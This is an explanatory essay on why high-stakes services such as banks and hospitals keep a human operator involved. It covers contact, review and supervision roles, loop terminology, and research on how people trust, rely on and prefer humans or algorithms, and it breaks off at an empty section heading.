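# Trust and the human operator: why high-stakes services are required to keep a person involved, and how the quality of that involvement is specified

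## What a human operator does in an automated service

Banks, hospitals, insurers, transport firms and public offices now use software for many exchanges that staff once handled. Some of these services are high-stakes, meaning that an error can seriously harm a person's health, safety, finances, liberty or legal position. A human operator is a person in such a service who serves customers, reviews the software's output or supervises the software while it runs. Lawmakers increasingly require organisations to keep an operator available or to involve one in the decision.

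An invented case helps show where in an automated service the human operator can be placed. Ruth is buying a flat. On a Friday morning she tells her bank to send £40,000 to her solicitor, who needs it by one o'clock to complete the purchase. If the money is late, she will owe the seller interest and could lose the flat. The bank's fraud system matches the payment to a pattern common in recent scams, stops it and freezes her account. Nobody at the bank has looked at the payment. Ruth rings the number on the back of her card and a chatbot answers. It asks her to describe the problem, tells her that her account is under review and offers to text her a link to advice about scams.

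Real customers have had similar mornings. *DRN-4797599*, a 2024 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, describes how Santander's fraud system blocked a house buyer's £25,000 payment to a solicitor. The buyer, Miss R, said she had told the bank beforehand that she was buying a house. Ruth's chatbot is ordinary too. The CFPB (2023), the US consumer finance regulator, has noted that banks brought in chatbots largely to cut the cost of human agents.

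### Contact, review and supervision

Ruth might need any of three people. A contact person explains to her what has happened and passes on what she says. A reviewer looks at her payment and decides whether the freeze should stand, before or after it takes effect. A supervisor monitors the whole fraud system, probably without knowing about Ruth's case, and can change its settings or switch it off if it stops too many genuine payments.

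A service can have any one of these without the others. Miss R reached a contact person quickly, but the agent could only advise her to wait a few hours for the fraud team to finish its checks. The bank released the money later that day. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5849948*, from early 2026, the gap between contact and review was longer. NatWest's system had stopped a transfer of about £14,000 by a customer, Miss D. When the bank first called her, it put her straight into a queue. It later failed to ring back as promised, then sent her to an automated line that required her 16-digit card number, which she had difficulty entering because she is visually impaired. Miss D spoke to several members of staff that day, and only the last of them questioned her about the transfer and released it.

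Sometimes the contact person has no control over the system. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer, Isabel, who confirmed a flagged $2,000 transaction by phone and was told that the bank would restore her access. Later that day the bank blocked her card and internet banking again. She asked why but got no answer for five days, by which time she had lodged a complaint.

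A regulator can press for human review without requiring that customers be able to contact a person. In 2022 the CFPB prohibited Bank of America from freezing accounts solely on the result of an automated fraud filter, as the advisory firm Klaros reported. An order worded this way requires more than the filter's output before a freeze, which in practice will often mean a human reviewer, but it does not give customers anyone to call. Contact had been part of the problem, however. The accounts held unemployment benefits, and according to JD Supra, a legal news service, the regulator also alleged that the bank's fraud programme had made them difficult to unfreeze. The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

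Supervision matters most when an automated system handles many customers. In December 2022 the CFPB found that a faulty automated filter had led Wells Fargo to freeze more than a million accounts, and that the affected customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The order has since ended, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* records. A reviewer who lifted one of those freezes would have helped one customer, but someone has to monitor the filter's decisions as a whole to notice that the filter itself is faulty.

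In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons a regulator might want a human involved. Some concern performance, such as correcting errors or taking over when the machine breaks down. Apart from performance, a regulator may want the human to give reasons, respect the dignity of the person affected, take the blame, slow the process down, keep a job, link the system to its users, or stand in for other people and their values. They complain that policymakers rarely state their reason, and that without one nobody can tell whether adding the human has worked.

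### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe these arrangements by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in a case and produces an outcome. A human is in the loop when the machine's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If nobody does either, the human is out of the loop. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* defines the first two in much the same way and adds a human "in command", who shapes how an organisation uses and evaluates the system over time.

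At Ruth's bank, a human would be in the loop if an analyst had to approve each freeze before it took effect. A human would be on the loop if the system froze accounts by itself while an analyst watched the alerts and could lift any freeze. If the bank only checked a sample of freezes at the end of the month, the human would be "after the loop", a term from *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics. Ruth's contact person may not be in any of these positions.

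The speed of payments discourages banks from requiring prior approval. *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper without experiments, concludes that the out-of-the-loop arrangement best suits quick decisions. A payment leaves an account in seconds, so a bank that waited for an analyst each time would either delay every customer or let scams through. Freezing first and reviewing afterwards is the obvious compromise, but it burdens customers like Ruth.

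The vocabulary is not fully settled. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as "in the loop", including some people whom others would place "on the loop". They give the example of a company that screens job applicants by algorithm. If the software scans the CVs and video interviews and rejects people with no human oversight, humans are off the loop. If somebody can change or approve an individual result, a human is in the loop, whether or not that person is any good at the task. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use a stricter definition that requires the person to have some meaningful influence over particular cases. Several legal tests of human involvement also depend on whether the person has that influence.

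Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. Similarly, no human is in the loop at Ruth's bank if the task is to stop suspicious payments, but if it is to decide whether her money reaches the solicitor, the analyst who eventually reads her file is in the loop. Both descriptions are true of the same system, so a claim that a service "has a human in the loop" means little unless it is clear which decision is meant.

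### What makes the stakes high

How bad an error is depends on how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it. A wrongly blocked house payment can make someone lose a home, which is far more serious than a listener briefly being unable to play a song. A bank can lift a freeze in a minute, but money that has gone to a fraudster may never come back, so fraud systems tend to stop too many payments rather than too few. The ombudsman in Miss R's case defended this tendency by saying that if she really had been the target of a £25,000 fraud, she would have been glad of the block. That argument is sound when a wrongful block does little harm, which is not the case on completion day.

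When time is short, a delay that would otherwise be a nuisance can cause a loss that nobody can reverse. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer’s instructions over fraud concerns* (2026) describes a customer, Antonio, who was buying gold. His bank held the payment and did not clearly explain why until the Monday, after he had called several times over the weekend. By the time he had paid by other means, four days had passed, exchange rates had moved and the gold cost him an extra $5,000.

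The last component is dependence, or how hard it is for the customer to go elsewhere. Someone whose unemployment benefit is in a frozen account cannot switch to another account that afternoon. *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot*, a September 2026 Eastern Eye report on research by the charity Citizens Advice, makes the same point about electricity, banking and communications, which people cannot easily avoid. Of those who dealt with essential services without access to a human adviser, 44 per cent had delays in resolving their problem and 14 per cent gave up.

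### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on a service when one could come to harm and cannot fully check it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify depending on the service. Reliance is using the service or following its output, with or without trusting it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review that draws on philosophy and psychology, describes trust as belonging to the person who trusts and trustworthiness as belonging to what they trust. Both depend on the task. Ruth may trust her bank to look after her savings but not to answer the phone.

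People often rely on systems they do not trust. DECTA, a payments company with a commercial interest in the failings of banking apps, surveyed app users for *AI in Banking Apps*. Only 5.4 per cent said they would trust a chatbot most to fix a problem with their money, yet of the 1,162 who had had a payment blocked, 76.3 per cent ended up dealing with one. The survey also found trust without reliance, since 65.2 per cent put most trust in a human agent but only 19.2 per cent of those with a blocked payment managed to deal with a human throughout. The number of chatbot conversations would therefore be a very misleading measure of trust in chatbots. Partly for this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats reliance as a separate behaviour. It also notes that a person who accepts a machine's advice may have reached the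 same answer alone.

A service can also deserve more trust than it gets. Miss D found NatWest's questions intrusive and the call handler demeaning. The ombudsman listened to the recording and judged the questions a reasonable way to rule out a scam, but criticised the missed call, the poor lines and the card-number prompt, and thought £250 fair compensation for them. The bank was therefore trustworthy in one respect and fell short in others. Scammers rely on the opposite mismatch, in which the victim trusts somebody who does not deserve it. Milder cases of misplaced trust occur in honest firms. A customer in Isabel's position who believed the voice on the phone would have trusted a promise that the bank did not keep.

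Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) explains that there is broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement about trust. According to *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), I rely on you when I predict what you will do, and I trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. An AI system has no goodwill towards a patient, so on this account a patient can rely on it but not trust it as one trusts a doctor. This objection is useful even if we keep the broader definition of trust, because it shows that making a fraud filter more accurate would not enable it to owe Ruth an explanation, as a person at the bank can.

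Trustworthiness covers more than correct answers. *Update Opacity* (2026) distinguishes it from reliability, which means functioning correctly over time, and notes that European policy adds transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight, among other things. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Counting human oversight as part of trustworthiness creates a problem, because a bank then becomes more trustworthy by appointing an overseer, even if the overseer never catches a mistake.

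### Two questions about the human

Public debate often confuses whether a human operator makes people trust a service with whether the operator makes the service deserve that trust. The two questions require different evidence. Researchers can study customers to learn whether they trust their bank more when a person answers, but they have to study payment outcomes to learn whether a person at the bank releases more genuine payments without letting more scams through.

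Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether a human appears to be, which gives four combinations. The combinations apply to Ruth's account as follows.

| | A person decides | No person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth thinks a person is involved** | "Manifest humanity": an analyst rings her, asks about the flat and lifts the freeze | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a chatbot with a human name and photograph tells her it has looked into her case |
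| **Ruth thinks it is all automatic** | "Faux automation": an analyst reads her file and lifts the freeze, and she sees only a notice in the app | "Full automation": she passes an automatic identity check and the system unfreezes the account |

Appearances have some value. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that judges must step aside even when they only seem partial, because public faith in the courts matters apart from the result in any one case. But when appearance and reality differ, people cannot tell what they are dealing with and lose a fair chance to contest the decision. Firms have a motive to let the two differ, because customers are more willing to accept an automated service when a human appears to be involved.

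A harder test is whether the human operator improves outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and warns that simply adding a person does not ensure this. If a bank has a kind person answer the phone but gives them no access to the fraud system, they may win Ruth's trust without getting her £40,000 moved. Customers may also be unaware of human work that does help. A bank that doubles its team of analysts without telling anyone may get far more house payments through by one o'clock, while its customers still think the service is fully automated.

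## Why people ask for a human when the stakes are high

Ruth may want a person at the bank because she suspects the fraud system has mistaken her for a typical scam victim, because she feels a machine should not decide whether she gets her flat, or because she wants somebody to listen. Psychologists try to separate such reasons by giving randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed. One group reads that a doctor made a decision and another that a computer did, so any consistent difference in their answers comes from that change. Most of these experiments concern medicine and nearly all use imaginary cases, so they are more useful for identifying reasons than for predicting what a bank's customers will do.

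### Unusual cases

The best-known explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat people as average cases and miss what is unusual about them. Miss R's complaint against Santander was a version of this worry. The term comes from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). In a series of experiments, participants were less likely to use medical care from an AI than the same care from a human, and they would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round.

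Several of the experiments tested the explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. The result for other patients is the strongest evidence, because someone who simply thought computers were bad at medicine would object to them whoever the patient was.

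Researchers have disputed how much this worry counts against accuracy. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or AI, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that the average answer favoured the AI whenever it was more accurate. For skin cancer screening, the average was 4.64 when the AI was slightly better and 5.97 when it was much better. The original team replied that they had claimed a better AI attracted a weaker preference than an equally superior human did, not that people always reject AI.

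People treat a human provider as one advantage among several. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose among providers that differed in type (human or automated), accuracy and price. Type mattered most, followed closely by accuracy, with price far behind. But accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 per cent, and the order could easily change with a wider range.

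In a larger, more recent experiment of the same kind, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two versions of the visit six times, while the researchers randomly varied six features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an option. Having a clinician present raised that chance by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised it by 19.1 points and one better than a specialist by 32.5. Approval by the US drug and device regulator raised it by 11.1 points.

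These figures measure how much people value a clinician's presence, but not why they value it. A patient might want the clinician to notice something odd about the rash, to catch the AI's mistakes or just to be there. Uniqueness neglect can also be a complaint about clinicians. Bracic and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Frank and colleagues that patients were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they trusted AI and thought clinicians would ignore their unique characteristics.

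People may also overrate how well they understand human experts. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 participants for *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems a black box, and partly because they think they understand how doctors decide better than they do. Ruth might likewise think she understands how a fraud analyst decides, though she has never seen the analyst's reasoning.

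### Moral decisions

Some people object to a machine making certain decisions even if it makes them well. The classic evidence is Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, which reported nine studies of choices about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. Participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make the decision. For life-and-death choices on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

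People seem to prefer a human decision-maker even when a machine's decision turns out well. Bigman and Gray tested whether this preference comes from expecting machines to decide badly by telling participants how the decision turned out. In one story, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. His parents cannot be reached, and either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. Participants rated the decision as less acceptable from the computer (2.71) than from the doctor (3.43), even when they read that Jason had recovered fully.

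Bigman and Gray found that participants thought machines were less able than people to think and plan, and almost unable to feel. These beliefs statistically accounted for a good part of the aversion to letting machines decide. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make its decision significantly more acceptable. If the same holds in banking, a chatbot that tells Ruth it feels sorry will not make her more willing to let it decide.

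People were more willing to accept the computer as an adviser. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 picked the doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and only 4 the computer. Evidence of the computer's skill also helped, but only when people compared it directly with the doctor. When both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. But when separate groups each rated a single decision-maker, the higher success rate made no significant difference. Customers of a bank or hospital are usually in the same position, because nobody shows them the machine's record next to the staff's.

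It is unclear how much of this aversion would remain if a machine were making a decision in an ordinary service, such as whether to unfreeze an account. The participants in the experiments were online workers in the US and Canada, the dilemmas were extreme, and Bigman and Gray did not check whether people would object just as much to machines making decisions with no moral content.

Later work suggests that people object less to AI when the moral question is already settled. In five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*) found that consumers rated AI more favourably than humans at enforcing existing moral rules, for example by checking suppliers against a ban on forced labour. The researchers attribute this preference to the belief that an AI has no ulterior motives, whereas a human inspector may be lazy, ambitious or corrupt.

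### Discretion and accountability

Banks already use AI to enforce rules against fraud, and many of their customers may be happy with that. But the rule does not fit Ruth's case, and she wants somebody with the discretion to see that her payment is genuine and make an exception. The findings of Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that this discretion also carries a risk, because a person who can bend a rule for good reasons can also bend it for bad ones. The same customer might therefore want software to screen everyone's payments and a human to hear her own appeal.

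People may also want someone who can answer for the outcome. Reviewing earlier research, Nyilasy and colleagues write that when a high-stakes decision goes wrong, people want to ask questions, get explanations and hold someone responsible, and that the opacity of AI makes this hard. The argument is plausible, but their own experiments address a different question. Participants in Bigman and Gray's study chose a doctor advised by a computer, which is consistent with the argument, but they may equally have wanted compassion or discretion. To isolate the effect of accountability, researchers would have to keep the decision and the decision-maker the same and vary only whether a named person must answer for the result.

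Part of what people want from an accountable person is an explanation, which software can also give. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a small study using 18 moral dilemmas, found that an AI's recommendations without reasons shifted participants' judgements less than the other kinds of influence tested. When the AI gave reasons, it influenced them about as much as social pressure from other people. Ruth might therefore accept an automated explanation of the freeze, but she would still have nobody to hold responsible if the explanation were wrong and she lost the flat.

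### Being heard and being judged

Bracic and colleagues note that patients' trust in a doctor correlates with how empathetic and communicative the doctor seems and how well the doctor knows them, rather than directly with competence. Some people say they would give up accuracy for this kind of contact. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, a 2025 study of consultations before surgery, patients preferred a doctor with poorer information to an AI with much better information and no human contact. Patients who had just used an AI under a doctor's supervision did too.

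People do not necessarily write more kindly than machines. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, reports that people who compared doctors' answers with an AI's often preferred the AI's. In one study from 2023, evaluators chose the chatbot's answer 78.6 per cent of the time. The review suggests that doctors may still have the advantage when advice is very specific to the case or needs cultural understanding. Reading two answers side by side is also quite different from receiving bad news from someone.

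Mayer et al. (2026) gave 163 healthy volunteers bad news in a simulated consultation with either a human doctor or a supposed AI that a person secretly controlled. They measured stress through ratings and the hormone cortisol in saliva. The human consultations were more stressful, and volunteers remembered least from the chatbot. Stress was also higher among those who found the consultation more credible. These results may mean that people take news more seriously when a person delivers it, which could matter more to a hospital than whether they leave calm.

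Being heard also means being exposed to judgement, as Miss D felt during her call with NatWest. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments on this drawback by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In the first, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt, which came from unavoidable medical bills for some and frivolous spending for others. Most preferred to explain it to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing. In the second, with 744 people, participants chose the AI when they were embarrassed enough or the AI was skilled enough.

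In the third experiment, participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and the researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Those writing to a human justified their behaviour 33 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for those writing to an AI. This matters for fraud because a customer who has just sent money to a scammer may well feel foolish, and the bank needs the whole story quickly. A chatbot might get more of it. However, So warns that the advantage disappears if customers think a person will read the conversation later.

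### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes favour a machine's advice even when there is nothing to be embarrassed about. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called this "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw some advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured the influence of the advice as follows:

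weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 70 kg, sees advice of 80 kg and settles on 75 kg has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Participants gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

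Algorithm appreciation is compatible with the aversion that Bigman and Gray found. The question of what a stranger weighs has a correct answer and little depends on it, and people who take advice still make the final decision. The aversion Bigman and Gray found also differs from algorithm aversion in the narrower sense, which often follows seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Ruth could sensibly trust software to estimate the risk in her payment and still want a person to decide what to do about it.

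Many patients seem to want this division of labour. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, found nine studies that asked about it, and most patients preferred a doctor who uses AI to a doctor or AI alone. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a 2026 survey experiment, telling people that a health professional would oversee an AI device raised the odds by 47 per cent that they intended to use it. Telling them that the device had regulatory approval raised the odds by 73 per cent. The factors that increased trust in the device's results were expert endorsement and high performance. Oversight may therefore make people willing to use a device without convincing them that it is right. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) say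 that the effect of different forms of AI support on trust in these joint decisions is still poorly understood.

### What surveys find in different sectors

The broadest recent survey of trust in AI, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

In health care, many people want to know when AI is used and to have a say in its use, without necessarily wanting to exclude it. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 72 per cent thought it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. Around eight in ten wanted to know about its use in diagnosis, and 56 per cent even in scheduling appointments. Sixty-three per cent wanted more say over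 whether providers use it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, from 2025, found that 62 per cent of hospital patients in several countries favoured facilities that use AI to assist diagnosis. Support ranged from 46 per cent among those who said they knew nothing about AI to 80 per cent among self-described experts.

Public opinion about AI in finance and government depends heavily on the task. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 70 per cent of Americans said AI should help detect financial crime, while 60 per cent opposed giving it any role in decisions about governing the country. Many people who object to an automated freeze on their own account may therefore support the AI screening that triggered it.

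The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned focus groups on automated decisions in recruitment. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* describes participants who knew little about how the tools work and tended to see decisions as either human or fully automated. They worried about decisions made without human involvement and about software amplifying existing bias, as National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports. They also strongly wanted to know when and how employers use automation, according to Moss (2025), in *Job seekers crave transparency for ADM in recruitment*. Attitudes again depended on the task. The public sees some value in automated CV filtering but is warier of online behavioural assessments, according to Inside Privacy's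 *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Focus groups cannot show how many applicants share these concerns.

The most quoted figure for customer service comes from AnswerConnect, which reports that 85 per cent of 6,000 adults in the US, UK and Canada would rather speak to a real person than to AI when contacting a business. The company sells human call answering and uses the poll to promote it, so its figures are poor evidence either way.

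### What people say and what they do

Even an independent poll of this kind would measure only stated preference, which is what people say they would choose. Revealed preference is what they choose when they have to wait or pay. The two often differ because survey questions about humans and chatbots rarely include the waiting time or the price.

Health care shows how much those drawbacks can matter. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34 per cent of US adults use chatbots for health. Of all adults, 28 per cent said they did so to get information quickly, 22 per cent because of the low cost, and 18 per cent because of topics they were uncomfortable discussing. Even among people more concerned than excited about AI, 21 per cent used chatbots for health. Overall chatbot use has also grown, from 33 per cent of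 adults in 2024 to 49 per cent, according to Guskin and Schreier (2026) in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*.

People who use a machine when the stakes are high may still prefer a human. Many chatbot users are trying to understand a doctor's diagnosis or decide whether to see a doctor, so the chatbot has not replaced the human. Others, like many of the customers with blocked payments in DECTA's survey, have no real alternative, so their behaviour does not show what they prefer.

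Conjoint experiments are a step toward a better measure. In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, Ana Bracic explains that her team's study captures what patients choose, not just what they say is important. But the choices were hypothetical, every visit cost the same, and waiting time was not among the six features. The 18.4-point preference for a clinician therefore doesn't show what people would choose if seeing one cost more or meant a longer wait.

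A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a customer weighs a person against a chatbot in this way:

net value of the person = h − (w × extra wait) − (m × extra price)

Here h is how much the customer values having a person, all else being equal, w is how much they dislike each minute of waiting, and m is how much each pound matters to them. The customer chooses the person when the result is above zero. If the price is the same, the longest they will wait is h ÷ w. A customer whose limit is 20 minutes will truthfully tell a pollster that they prefer a human, but will choose the chatbot when the wait is half an hour.

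A bank could estimate these values by offering customers with a blocked payment a choice between a chatbot now and a person after a randomly assigned wait of up to an hour. The chatbot and the person would need the same power to release the money, or the experiment would measure demand for that power instead. The wait at which half the customers choose the chatbot would show how long a typical customer will wait for a person. The bank could ask a separate random group the usual survey question to find the stated preference. Charging people to reach a human in an emergency would be hard to defend, but the bank could vary the price by offering some customers a small credit for starting with the chatbot. Everyone should be able to switch to a person later, and the bank should record who does.

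The bank would also have to separate the size of the payment from its urgency. Ten minutes before her deadline, Ruth might use the chatbot because she cannot risk a queue, even though she wants to speak to a person far more than a customer with all weekend to sort out a £50 transfer does. Unless the bank recorded customers' deadlines, it could wrongly conclude that the people with the most to lose cared least about speaking to a human.

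## How trust in an automated service is built, lost and repaired

Ruth trusted her bank enough on Friday morning to send £40,000 through it. By lunchtime, after the fraud filter has stopped her, she probably trusts it less, and what the bank does next may change her opinion again. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust at each of these stages, though mostly in laboratories, and more often with robots and forecasting software than with banks.

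### Before the first use

People who have not yet used a service must judge it by signs other than experience. The best-known account of how people judge trustworthiness, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), concerns people at work rather than machines. It argues that we find others trustworthy for their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task in question, benevolence is wishing the other person well apart from any profit in it, and integrity is keeping to principles that the other person accepts. A solicitor who knows property law and likes a client but pads her bill has ability and benevolence but lacks integrity.

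Software cannot wish anyone well, so Lee and See proposed a parallel list for automation in 2004. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. A customer can doubt one of these without doubting the others. For example, someone who learns that banks brought in chatbots largely to save on staff may distrust a chatbot's purpose even if it answers every question correctly.

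New customers rarely know much about a service's performance or process, so they rely on other people's opinions. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams of people and robots, treats a colleague's opinion as indirect experience. When one person reports how much they trust a robot, another compares that report with their own level of trust and adjusts their trust in response. The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully, which is reasonable among colleagues but less so for online reviews or a bank's advertising.

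Institutions can also give people a reason to trust a service they have little experience of. Ruth has never inspected her bank's fraud system, but she knows that the bank is licensed and that an ombudsman can order it to pay compensation. These protections limit what she could lose if the bank lets her down, so she can sensibly depend on it with less evidence. The same reasoning may explain why regulatory approval made patients more willing to use medical AI in the survey experiments.

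### Learning from experience

Once people start using a service, we can think of their trust as an estimate that they revise after each success or failure. Failures usually count for more. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers, in which T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

after a success: new T = T + 0.05(1 − T)

after a failure: new T = T − 0.4T

One failure lowers a customer's trust from 0.80 to 0.48. Each success then closes a twentieth of the remaining gap between the customer's trust and full trust, so the first success adds only 0.026, and after n successes the gap is 0.52 × 0.95ⁿ. Trust takes 19 successes to return to 0.80. A customer who makes one payment a week would need more than four months to recover from a single failed payment.

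The rule also assumes that the customer notices every success, but hardly anyone notices when a fraud filter lets a payment through. Customers do notice a frozen account, so trust at a real bank may recover more slowly than calculated.

A published model, fitted to data, has a similar shape. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust as a probability distribution (a Beta distribution) whose average is:

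trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Here α is the favourable evidence so far and β is the unfavourable evidence. Each success adds a fixed amount, wₛ, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. Both wₛ and w_f differ from person to person, as do the starting values of α and β, which represent a person's trust before the first encounter.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated surveillance drones. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given a participant's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most participants w_f was larger than w_s, so the asymmetry in the invented rule has some basis in data.

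Under the invented rule, a failure always destroys 40 per cent of trust, even after years of good service. In Guo and Yang's model, evidence accumulates, so each new event matters less. Suppose each success adds 20 to α and each failure adds 50 to β, as in one of their illustrations. A new customer with α at 80 and β at 20 has trust of 0.80, as does a long-standing customer with α at 800 and β at 200. One failure lowers the new customer's trust to 0.53 but the long-standing customer's only to 0.76. Both then need ten successes to return to 0.80. If bank customers behave in this way, freezing someone's first large payment reduces their trust far more than freezing their hundredth.

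Not everyone followed the pattern. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had trust that tracked the drones' performance and then settled, "oscillators" had trust that fluctuated, and "disbelievers" had trust that stayed low however the drones performed. Four people reported almost no trust throughout. A bank could not win over customers with so little trust just by making its software more accurate.

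Learning was also easier in the experiment than it is in most services. Participants saw immediately whether the drones had been right, and they did this 100 times in about an hour, while Ruth may deal with her bank's fraud team once in ten years. The model assumes that the machine's reliability stays the same, but companies now update their AI systems often, so a failure last year may be weak evidence of how reliable the current version is.

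### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the service performs. People who trust a service too little avoid it when it would have helped, and people who trust it too much depend on it when they should check it. In people whose job is to check the machine, this excess trust can become automation bias.

Guo and Yang's model shows how an ordinary customer could end up with too little trust. If a service succeeds a fraction r of the time, trust eventually settles at:

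long-run trust = r × wₛ ÷ (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)

When successes and failures count equally, this equals r, and trust is calibrated. When failures count for more, trust settles below r. The invented rule gives the same formula, with weights of 0.05 and 0.4, but trust keeps fluctuating around that level. The next table gives the results for different levels of reliability.

| Share of successes | Long-run trust if failures count equally | If failures count 2.5 times as much | If failures count 8 times as much (the invented rule) |
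|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Customers who give failures more weight than successes also gain more trust when a service becomes more reliable. Under the invented rule, raising a service's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent increases trust by 0.40, compared with 0.09 under equal weights. Giving failures more weight can be reasonable. A successful payment saves Ruth a little trouble, but a failed one could lose her the flat, so she has good reason to be warier than the success rate alone would justify. She should estimate how much harm the service might do her, which depends only partly on its success rate.

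Trust can also be right on average but poorly calibrated for particular tasks. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions about balances correctly but only 60 per cent of questions about frozen accounts. A customer who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time is too wary of it on balances and too trusting on freezes. Lee and See used a separate term, specificity, for how far people vary their trust between parts of a system and between occasions. In a high-stakes service, specificity may matter more than the overall level of trust, since customers learn mostly from easy, routine requests and then carry that trust into an emergency.

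Customers also have less opportunity than professionals to calibrate their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which people can decide case by case whether to follow the machine from tasks they hand over entirely, such as driving. A doctor can reject an AI's suggestion for one patient and accept it for the next, but Ruth cannot choose to use her bank's fraud filter for groceries and not for a house purchase.

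### Algorithm aversion

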